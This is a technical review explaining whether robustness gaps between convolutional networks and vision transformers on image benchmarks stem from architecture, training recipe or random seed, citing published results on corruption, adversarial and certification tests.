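# Structural and training-dependent explanations of robustness differences between neural architectures

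## Robustness tests, image-recognition architectures and training recipes

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic operations using numerical weights learned from labelled examples. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly when they come from the same source as the training images. Robustness is how much of that accuracy the classifier keeps when images are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation.

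A network's architecture consists of its layers, their connections and the operations they perform, but not the weights learned in training. The training recipe is everything engineers choose about training, including the data and the loss function. A training run applies a recipe to an architecture with its own random seed, and the resulting weights are a checkpoint. Robustness tests measure checkpoints, so every score reflects the architecture, recipe and run together.

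Two checkpoints can match in clean accuracy and still differ widely on corrupted images, whether or not they share an architecture. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues) compared different architectures and concluded that vision transformers with enough pretraining data are at least as robust as convolutional networks. Training can also produce a large gap within a single architecture, as results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, show. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports clean accuracy of 76.1% after ordinary training and 75.8% after training with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort the training images. On corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) gives accuracy of 39.2% for ordinary training and 58.1%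 for the combined methods.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness across training methods. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares five ways of altering training images and reports only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. All five lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, but PixMix still improved robustness despite a drop of 2.6 points. StyleAug slightly raised clean accuracy on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and reduced robustness. Matching two networks on clean accuracy therefore does little to rule out the training recipe as the cause of a robustness gap between them.

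### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so a given pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which has 50 layers with weights. The first layer applies 64 filters of 7×7 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, and turns a 224×224 image into a 112×112 grid. A pooling step halves the grid's width and height. Sixteen blocks follow, each with a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution, and the grid shrinks in stages to 7×7 while the description of each position grows to 2,048 numbers. A shortcut adds each block's input $x$ to its output, giving $y = F(x) + x$. He and colleagues added shortcuts because stacking more layers without them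 had raised the error even on the training images. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over a batch of images, follows every convolution. The ReLU activation function sets negative values to zero, which lets the network compute more than weighted sums. After the last block, the network averages over all positions, and a final layer turns the result into 1,000 category scores.

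The vision transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, starts by cutting the image into squares, typically 16×16 pixels. A 224×224 image yields 196 such patches of 768 numbers each. A linear layer converts every patch into a vector, to which the network adds a learned position embedding, since the later layers would otherwise ignore the order of the patches. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence and eventually supplies the prediction. Each block then performs two steps:

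$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own statistics and needs no batch. The MLP is a pair of ordinary layers that treats every vector separately and uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information. From each vector a head computes a query, a key and a value, and collects them in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

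$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. Each patch receives a weighted average of all patches' values, with weights that depend on how well its query matches their keys. Attention computes these weights anew for each image and covers the whole image from the first block, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every image and covers only a local neighbourhood.

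Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their best models on up to 300 million images and found that ViT did comparatively poorly when trained on ImageNet alone. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture but changed the training recipe. Their data-efficient image transformer, DeiT, reached 83.1% clean accuracy when trained only on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for the same-sized ViT at the same image resolution. The small version, DeiT-S, has 12 blocks, six attention heads and vectors of 384 numbers.

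DeiT-S is often compared with ResNet-50 because the two are close in size, at about 22 and 25 million parameters. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet, and they reached clean accuracies of 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

The architectures nevertheless differ in many parts at once, and "convolution versus attention" is shorthand for all of these differences. Convolutional layers have locality and translation equivariance built in, so nearby pixels interact first and shifting the image shifts the internal map with it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLP layers in ViT have these properties, and that the network must learn spatial relations between patches from data. The contrast is not total, since software commonly implements ViT's patch step as a convolution with a 16×16 kernel that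 moves 16 pixels at a time. The architectures also differ in kernel size, activation function and normalisation.

### What a training recipe contains

A training recipe specifies the data, including any pretraining, which means training first on another, usually larger, dataset. It also specifies how the weights are initialised, the loss function that scores each prediction, and the optimiser that uses the loss to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the classic optimiser, while AdamW is one that adapts the step size to each weight. The schedule sets how long training lasts and how the learning rate, the overall step size, changes during training.

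Regularisation discourages a network from memorising its training set. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less than certain, and stochastic depth skips random blocks during training. Data augmentation works on the images themselves, and three methods recur throughout the literature on convolutional networks and transformers:

- RandAugment, as *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes it, draws distortions with equal probability and applies them all at one shared strength.
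- Mixup, the method of *mixup* (2017), blends two whole images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle of one image into another and mixes the labels by area.

The table lists the two architectures with the training recipes their designers used. Comparing a standard checkpoint of each varies every factor in the table at once.

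| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of the image | overlapping 7×7 convolution | separate 16×16 patches |
| Mixing between positions | mainly 3×3 convolutions | self-attention over all patches |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU |
| Normalisation | batch | layer |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Passes through the data | up to about 120 | 300 |
| Learning rate | tenfold cuts | smooth cosine decay |
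| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Augmentation | rescaling, crops, flips, colour changes | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing, repeated augmentation |
| Other regularisation | none | label smoothing, stochastic depth |

Training choices have large effects even on clean accuracy. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from about 76% with older recipes to 80.4% with a newer one, without changing its architecture. When Touvron and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD in the main training phase, the accuracy of their larger transformer, DeiT-B, fell from 81.8% to 74.5%. In two other trials, they removed a single regularisation method and accuracy ended below 5%. They note that this may be because the remaining settings no longer suited the network.

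A training recipe can also involve a second architecture. In distillation, a network learns from the outputs of a trained "teacher" as well as from the labels, and Touvron and colleagues used a convolutional teacher for some of their DeiT transformers. The predictions of a transformer trained on labels alone differed from the teacher's on 13.3% of images, compared with 10.2% for a distilled one. Some of the extra agreement may reflect the distilled network's higher accuracy, but a distilled DeiT's robustness is still harder to attribute to its architecture than an undistilled one's.

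### Corrupted, filtered and stylised images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to image damage. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

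$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions and expresses it as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. The ResNet-50 scores 76.7 with ordinary training and 53.6 with AugMix and DeepAugment. Some papers report plain accuracy on ImageNet-C instead.

A network with fewer errors on clean images will tend to have a lower mCE than another network, even if corruption raises both error rates by the same number of points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from the numerator and the denominator before dividing. They ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions but allow other distortions, so a training recipe may include augmentation that resembles the test.

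Changes made to a trained model at test time can also affect its robustness score. Batch normalisation normally uses statistics stored during training. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* shows that adapting these statistics to the corrupted images raises the ordinary ResNet-50's score from 39.2% to 48.7% without retraining. Layer normalisation stores no such statistics, so a standard ViT cannot be adjusted this way.

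ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that are hard to classify. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 ImageNet categories, discarded every one that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right, and then picked clear examples by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after filtering and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 images. Models are scored on accuracy, which the researchers estimate at about 90% for humans. The filter deliberately selects against ResNet-50, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues also point out, so another model's lead over ResNet-50 on this test partly reflects how the images were chosen. The augmentation that cut mCE by 23 points raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%.

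Stylized-ImageNet tests whether a network can recognize objects without their usual textures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created it by repainting each ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the surface texture but largely preserves the object's shape. In a separate set of 1,280 images, shape and texture conflict, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. On that set, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet chose the shape category in 22% of the cases where it chose either shape or texture. The same architecture trained on Stylized-ImageNet did so in 81%, so ResNet-50's preference for texture depends at least partly on its training data.

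### Adversarial attacks and adversarial training

The tests above measure typical performance on a chosen set of images. In adversarial tests, an attacker looks for the worst case and may add any change $\delta$ to an image as long as the size of $\delta$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$. Under the most common measure of size, $\ell_\infty$, no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, so a limit of 4/255 allows each value to shift by up to four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

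Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It computes how the loss $L$ changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and returns to the permitted set $S$ whenever it has stepped outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

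where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the return to the permitted set. A number after the name, as in PGD-100, gives the number of steps. Adversarial robustness is then the share of images that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

A failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, so this share can only overstate the true robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to its usual loss function. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant does not change its decisions, but it can shrink the gradient to zero and leave PGD with no direction to follow. Their AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks,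 one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients. Applied to more than 50 published models, it gave lower robustness than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A comparison that uses only PGD may therefore rank some networks as more robust just because their gradients are less useful to the attack.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the recipe. Mądry and colleagues state its goal as a min-max problem:

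$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum searches for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images, averaged over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, each training step runs an attack on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the results. Because this takes a lot of computation, Bai and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at a limit of 4/255 and tested with stronger ones. Two recipes may therefore also differ in the strength of the training attack.

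### Certification

Certification proves that no harmful change exists within the limit, whereas an attack searches for one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists for each image but had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks, from conservative methods, which may fail to certify a safe image. For the same network and limit, true robustness is at least the certified robustness and at most the accuracy under attack.

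Their own method works with any architecture. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the category that the network chooses most often. If the top category has probability at least $p_A$ and every other at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change for any alteration with $\ell_2$ length (the square root of the summed squared changes) below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

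where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. Because the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, and it covers the noise-averaged classifier, not the original network. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. More noise allows larger radii at a cost in accuracy: with $\sigma = 1$ they certified 12% at a radius of 3, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

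## Three explanations of a robustness gap and what each predicts

Let $R(a,t,s;e)$ be the score of architecture $a$ on robustness test $e$ after training with recipe $t$ and random seed $s$, where higher scores mean greater robustness. The test is a separate variable because an architecture may be more robust than another to corrupted images but less robust to adversarial attacks. Wightman and colleagues similarly write clean accuracy as a function of architecture, training and noise, though their noise term also includes overfitting from trying many settings and keeping the best result.

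### Splitting a score into its parts

Take one test, a set of architectures and a set of recipes, and suppose that researchers train every architecture with every recipe many times. Each score then splits into five parts:

$$R(a,t,s;e) = \mu + A_a + T_t + I_{a,t} + \eta_{a,t,s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all architecture-recipe pairs. The architecture effect $A_a$ is the average score of architecture $a$ across the recipes, minus $\mu$. The recipe effect $T_t$ is the average score of recipe $t$ across the architectures, minus $\mu$. The interaction $I_{a,t}$ is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting $\mu$, $A_a$ and $T_t$. The noise $\eta_{a,t,s}$ is the score of one run minus the average score of its pair. All five parts can change with the test.

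If two architectures, P and Q, share a recipe, its effect cancels, and Q's average lead is

$$G(t) = (A_Q - A_P) + (I_{Q,t} - I_{P,t})$$

Many published comparisons train each architecture once, using its own training recipe. The measured robustness gap then includes the difference between the recipes' effects and random variation between training runs, as well as any effect of architecture.

In a run-dependent explanation, the gap comes from noise, meaning that one run happened to turn out well or the other badly. In a recipe-dependent explanation, it comes from the difference between recipe effects. Both explanations are training-dependent. In a structural explanation, the gap comes from the architecture effect, and $G(t)$ keeps its sign for every recipe in a stated range. When the interaction is large, $G(t)$ changes greatly between recipes, and neither the architecture nor the recipe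 alone accounts for the gap. A gap can also have more than one cause. For example, six points of a ten-point lead could come from the architecture and four from the recipe.

### One published gap, three possible tables

Suppose engineers usually train P with recipe 1 and Q with recipe 2, and published robust accuracy is 40% for P and 50% for Q. The table below uses invented numbers to complete this comparison in three ways. All entries are percentages averaged over many seeds.

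| | P, recipe 1 | P, recipe 2 | Q, recipe 1 | Q, recipe 2 | Q's lead, recipe 1 | Q's lead, recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap persists | 40 | 44 | 46 | 50 | +6 | +6 |
| Gap vanishes | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap reverses | 40 | 54 | 44 | 50 | +4 | −4 |

The published figures are the same in every row. Where the gap persists, the architecture accounts for six of the ten points and the recipe for four. Where it vanishes, the recipe accounts for all ten. Where it reverses, both architectures average 47%, so the architecture effect is zero, yet the choice of architecture still matters under either recipe. The interaction is two points in size, but it cancels when P with recipe 1 is compared with Q with recipe 2, as it does in every two-by-two table, because the interaction terms in opposite corners are always equal. Comparing two architectures, each with its own recipe, therefore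 gives no information about the interaction, however many seeds are used.

Wightman and colleagues published a real table of this kind for clean accuracy. They tuned one 300-epoch training recipe, A2, for ResNet-50 and another, T2, for DeiT-S, and trained each architecture with both recipes. On the ImageNet validation set, ResNet-50 led by 0.3 points with A2 (79.9% against 79.6%), and DeiT-S led by 1.2 points with T2 (80.4% against 79.2%). On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 test photographs, DeiT-S led by 0.2 points with A2 and 1.3 points with T2.

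The smaller of these leads are hard to tell from noise. Over 100 seeds of ResNet-50 with A2, the standard deviation was 0.10 points on the validation set and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2. If DeiT-S varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two models has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points on the validation set and 0.33 on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-50's lead of 0.3 is then about two standard deviations, and DeiT-S's lead of 0.2 on ImageNet-V2 is less than one. The leads with T2 are far too large to be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence for the interaction, since DeiT-S gains much more from T2 than ResNet-50 does, but the reversal depends on a narrow margin.

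### What should happen when something changes

Each explanation makes different predictions about what further training would show.

| Explanation of Q's lead | New seeds, same recipes | One recipe for both | A component of Q built into P, recipes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-dependent | average lead shrinks towards zero | no stable lead | no change beyond the spread between seeds |
| Recipe-dependent | lead remains | lead disappears | lead remains |
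| Structural | lead remains | lead keeps its direction | lead shrinks if that component causes it |
| Interaction | lead remains | size or direction depends on the recipe chosen | effect depends on the recipe |

Retraining with new seeds can rule out a run-dependent explanation but cannot separate the other three. Researchers can separate those by training each architecture with both recipes. Comparing only P trained with recipe 2 and Q trained with recipe 1 may mislead. In the first row of the invented table, Q still leads that comparison, by 46% to 44%. But if the architecture contributed four points and the recipe six, P would lead by two points, even though Q would lead whenever both used the same recipe.

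Changing a component addresses the narrower question of which part of an architecture is responsible for the gap. A structural explanation may be right that the architecture causes the gap even if the usual account of the mechanism is wrong. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) warn against crediting self-attention whenever a transformer wins, because modern convolutional networks have borrowed other parts of the transformer design, such as GELU and layer normalisation, and these may account for much of the robustness. The test can also miss components that matter, because if two components can each do the same job, removing only one may change nothing.

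### How strong a structural claim is

Structural claims come in three strengths, which differ in the sets of weights and recipes they cover.

An all-weights claim is a claim that a property holds for every setting of the weights, including random ones. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) built a network with such a property. Ordinary convolutional networks shrink their internal grids by keeping, for example, every second position, so moving the image by one pixel changes which values are kept. Chaman and Dokmanić's layer compares all the possible sub-grids and keeps the one with the largest overall magnitude. A shift only changes the order of the sub-grids, so the layer picks the same values either way. ResNets with this layer gave an image and its shifted copy the same label 100% of the time, even before training. This result assumes that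 pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. With ordinary padding and cropping, a trained ResNet-18 with this layer gave both images the same label 95.1% of the time.

A training recipe can produce nearly the same property as an architectural change, but the property can hold less well on images unlike the training data. Chaman and Dokmanić also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images. Its predicted label stayed the same after a shift for 97.8% of normal test images but only 84.9% of upside-down ones, which were unlike anything in its training set. For the network with the new layer, the figure was 100% on both. However, that network's accuracy on the upside-down images was 44.8%, against 45.0% for the one trained on shifted images, so its more consistent predictions were no more often correct.

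*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, notes that a network whose output is always zero is perfectly shift-invariant and useless. Similarly, a claim that holds for all weights cannot guarantee high robust accuracy, because every standard classifier has some weights that give all images the same label. Such claims concern stability, and accuracy has to come from training. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant are an example. This constant, $L$, is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. If the top category's score exceeds the second-highest score by a margin $M$, no change of $\ell_2$ length below $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change the predicted category. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe layers that keep $L$ at or below 1 whatever their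 parameters. They add that without a loss function that enlarges $M$, the guaranteed distances are correct but close to zero.

A trained-weights claim can be about accuracy, but it covers only the weights that ordinary training reaches, so it depends on what counts as ordinary. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of a ResNet respond most consistently to clean and corrupted versions of an image near the start of training, and that further training reduces this consistency. When they froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state and then training them slowly gave 43.1%. "ResNet-50 has fragile early layers" is thus a fair description of the network after standard training, but a modest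 change to the training schedule makes it less true without changing the architecture.

The weakest version is that $A_Q$ exceeds $A_P$ on average over the recipes that researchers happened to test. In Wightman and colleagues' table, DeiT-S leads on the validation set by an average of 0.45 points, although it loses with one of the two recipes, A2. A third recipe with the same result as A2 would cut the average to 0.2. The claim counts as a structural explanation here only if $A_Q$ also exceeds $A_P$ under every recipe in the range. Estimates of the architecture's share of the variation are also sensitive to the sample. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), a study of vehicle-collision detection, that share fell from 94% to 50% once every architecture contributed the same number of experiments.

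### How an architecture acts through training

An architecture determines which functions a network can compute. It also shapes the gradients that training follows, and so influences which of those functions training finds. An effect that arises through the gradients still comes from the architecture, but it may appear only under training recipes that depend heavily on those gradients.

ReLU is a clear example. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero, and Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, suspected that this jump harms adversarial training, which relies on gradients for the attack as well as for the weight updates. They trained ResNet-50 networks that always used ReLU to compute their outputs, but they replaced ReLU's slope with a smooth one when calculating gradients. Accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255 changed as follows:

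| Where training used the smooth slope | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 33.0% |
| in constructing the attack | 34.5% |
| in updating the weights | 35.8% |
| in both | 36.9% |

All four trained networks contained the same operations, so the test-time attack used the same kind of gradient on each. Building the smooth function into the network raised the figure to 38.7%. Of the total gain of 5.7 points, 3.9 therefore came without changing the functions the network could compute. This report counts a smooth slope used only in training as part of the recipe and a smooth activation function, which also provides that slope, as part of the architecture.

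Without adversarial training, this advantage does not appear at the same limit. Bai and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with ReLU, and an ordinarily trained DeiT-S, with GELU, both scored 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Smooth activation functions may therefore improve robustness at this limit across adversarial-training recipes but make no measurable difference across ordinary ones, so a claim that their advantage is structural needs to state which recipes it covers.

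### Items that fit under either heading

Under these definitions, everything about a model belongs to either its architecture or its training recipe. But several features don't clearly belong to either, and researchers have classified them differently.

The same measurements can support different explanations of a robustness gap, depending on whether the activation function counts as architecture or as part of the training recipe. In a well-known result, Bai and colleagues closed the gap between adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S by giving ResNet-50 the transformer's GELU, which they described as adopting the transformer's training recipe. This report counts the activation function as architecture because it is an operation the network performs, and *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) also classifies it as architecture. A researcher who counts GELU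 as part of the recipe will give it to both networks when equalising their recipes, see the gap close and call it recipe-dependent. One who counts it as architecture will leave ReLU in ResNet-50, see the gap remain and call it structural, though not a result of attention. Describing the change as replacing ReLU with GELU avoids the dispute.

Input resolution can also be classed as part of either the architecture or the training recipe. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the architectural choices that affect robustness to noise. One of the paper's pairs of vision transformers scored 62.2% on noisy images at 224×224 pixels and 60.2% at 384×384, although the higher-resolution model was about two points better on clean images. Wightman and colleagues list resolution among the settings of a training recipe, and one of their recipes trains at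 160×160 pixels and tests at 224×224. A vision transformer with 16×16 patches performs the same kinds of operation at both of Kim and colleagues' resolutions but handles 576 patches at the higher one and 196 at the lower, so whether the two versions count as different architectures is a matter of convention.

Preprocessing constants look even less like architecture. Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a mean $m$ from each colour channel and divides by a spread $\sigma$. When the first layer is linear, as a vision transformer's patch step is, it can absorb both operations:

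$$W\,\frac{x-m}{\sigma} + b = W'x + b', \qquad W' = \frac{W}{\sigma}, \quad b' = b - \frac{Wm}{\sigma}$$

Whatever the constants, the first layer's weights can be set to give exactly the same function, so the constants cannot change what the architecture is able to compute. Different constants can still lead training to a different result, because the same starting weights then represent a different function and the gradients have a different scale. Kim and colleagues attribute much of one family's noise sensitivity to these constants, so this small detail could have a large effect on a comparison.

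Initial weights can provide a constraint that is usually built into the architecture. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, with most of the weights set to zero and the rest repeated. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) rewrote an untrained three-layer convolutional network in this form and then trained it on CIFAR-10 with all its weights free to change. It reached a clean accuracy of about 62.5%, compared with 57.5% for the same fully connected architecture from an ordinary random start and about 72% for the convolutional network. When they trained the network as a convolutional one for around 20 epochs before freeing the weights, its final accuracy exceeded that of the convolutional network. Part of the benefit of convolution on this task therefore came from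 the starting weights, which count as part of the training recipe. The experiment did not measure robustness, but the same ambiguity between architecture and recipe would apply to it.

*Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) initialises a transformer's attention with a convolution-like pattern without changing the architecture. Such a network does not fit clearly on either side of a comparison between convolution and attention. It may also need its own training settings, because *Procedural Core* (2026), which tests another structured initialisation, cautions that the best settings for that initialisation may differ from those developed for random weights.

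The same mathematical constraint can be built into an architecture or imposed through training. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. A penalty in the loss function pushes the weights towards matrices that satisfy the constraint, but only approximately. A formula built into the layer converts any parameters into suitable weights, which supports an all-weights claim. An optimiser can also start from suitable weights and take only steps that preserve the constraint, an approach that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled to networks of one to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. With this third method, the same layer could in principle hold unsuitable weights, so the guarantee is a proven trained-weights claim that covers only the weights this optimiser can reach.

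By the definitions used here, pretraining is part of the recipe, but many researchers download pretrained checkpoints and treat them as fixed objects. Kim and colleagues list the choice of a supervised vision transformer over one from CLIP, a method that learns by matching images with captions, as an architectural pattern, though they say the two have almost the same architecture. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger models were generally less robust than smaller ones in the CLIP family, but more robust in the DINO v2 family, which learns from images alone. These are separate facts about two kinds of model if the pretraining method is part of the model, but if it is part of the recipe, the effect of size reverses with the recipe and no structural claim about size holds across both. However, the families cover different sizes, and the largest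 DINO v2 model, ViT-g/14, has no CLIP counterpart in the comparison, which may explain some of the reversal.

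## How much robustness varies between repeated training runs

Training one architecture twice with the same recipe produces two different networks, because each run's random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random distortions in data augmentation. These differences produce the noise term $\eta_{a,t,s}$, and the plausibility of a run-dependent explanation depends on how large that noise usually is. On some robustness tests, the noise is more than twenty times as large as on clean images.

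### Equal accuracy, different weaknesses

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on ordinary test data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Details such as the seed decide which of these models training returns. The models may still treat unfamiliar images differently, because neither the training data nor the ordinary test data determines how a model should treat such images.

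In one example, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random initialisation at that stage. They checked how well the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. Two of the resulting networks gave nearly identical results for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different results for a fifth, new type.

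For their main image recognition experiment, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same recipe but different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT (Big Transfer), a larger ResNet pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection, 30 times from a single pretrained checkpoint. They tested both groups on ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, all in percentage points.

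| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unmodified | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen ResNet-50 runs differ by an average of 2.7 points on pixelated images and only about 0.1 on clean ones. The best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelation. The variation between runs differs greatly between corruptions, and pretraining does not always reduce it. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelation but more on contrast.

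A run's accuracy on one type of image corruption was hard to predict from its clean accuracy or its accuracy on other corruptions. The 95% confidence intervals for all these correlations included zero. With 50 runs, such an interval extends almost 0.3 either side of a small correlation, so the data rule out strong relationships but not modest ones. ObjectNet was a partial exception, since BiT's accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.47 with its clean accuracy.

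The runs also made different mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of this increase comes from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, because networks that make more errors can disagree on more images.

D'Amour and colleagues call a failure "structural" when it comes from a conflict between the training data and the conditions in which people use the model. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions in the training photographs. The ink improves predictions on similar photographs but may be absent when the classifier is in use. Every network trained well on those photographs should share this weakness, whereas weaknesses due to underspecification differ between runs. A structural explanation of a robustness gap is different from both ideas,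 because it attributes the gap to the architecture. ResNet-50's average fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% under pixelation is common to its runs and could come from the architecture, the training recipe or both. Underspecification concerns the spread of 2.4 points around that average.

### Lucky seeds and ordinary accuracy

Researchers have studied the effect of seeds on clean accuracy in much more detail than their effect on robustness. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training with 500 seeds raised the average to 90.70% and left the standard deviation almost unchanged, at 0.20.

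Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, two ResNet-50s and a vision transformer, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.11 points, and the best and worst seeds were about 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. These figures probably understate how much full training varies, because all runs of a network began from the same pretrained weights. Still, the standard deviations are close to the 0.10 points that Wightman and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

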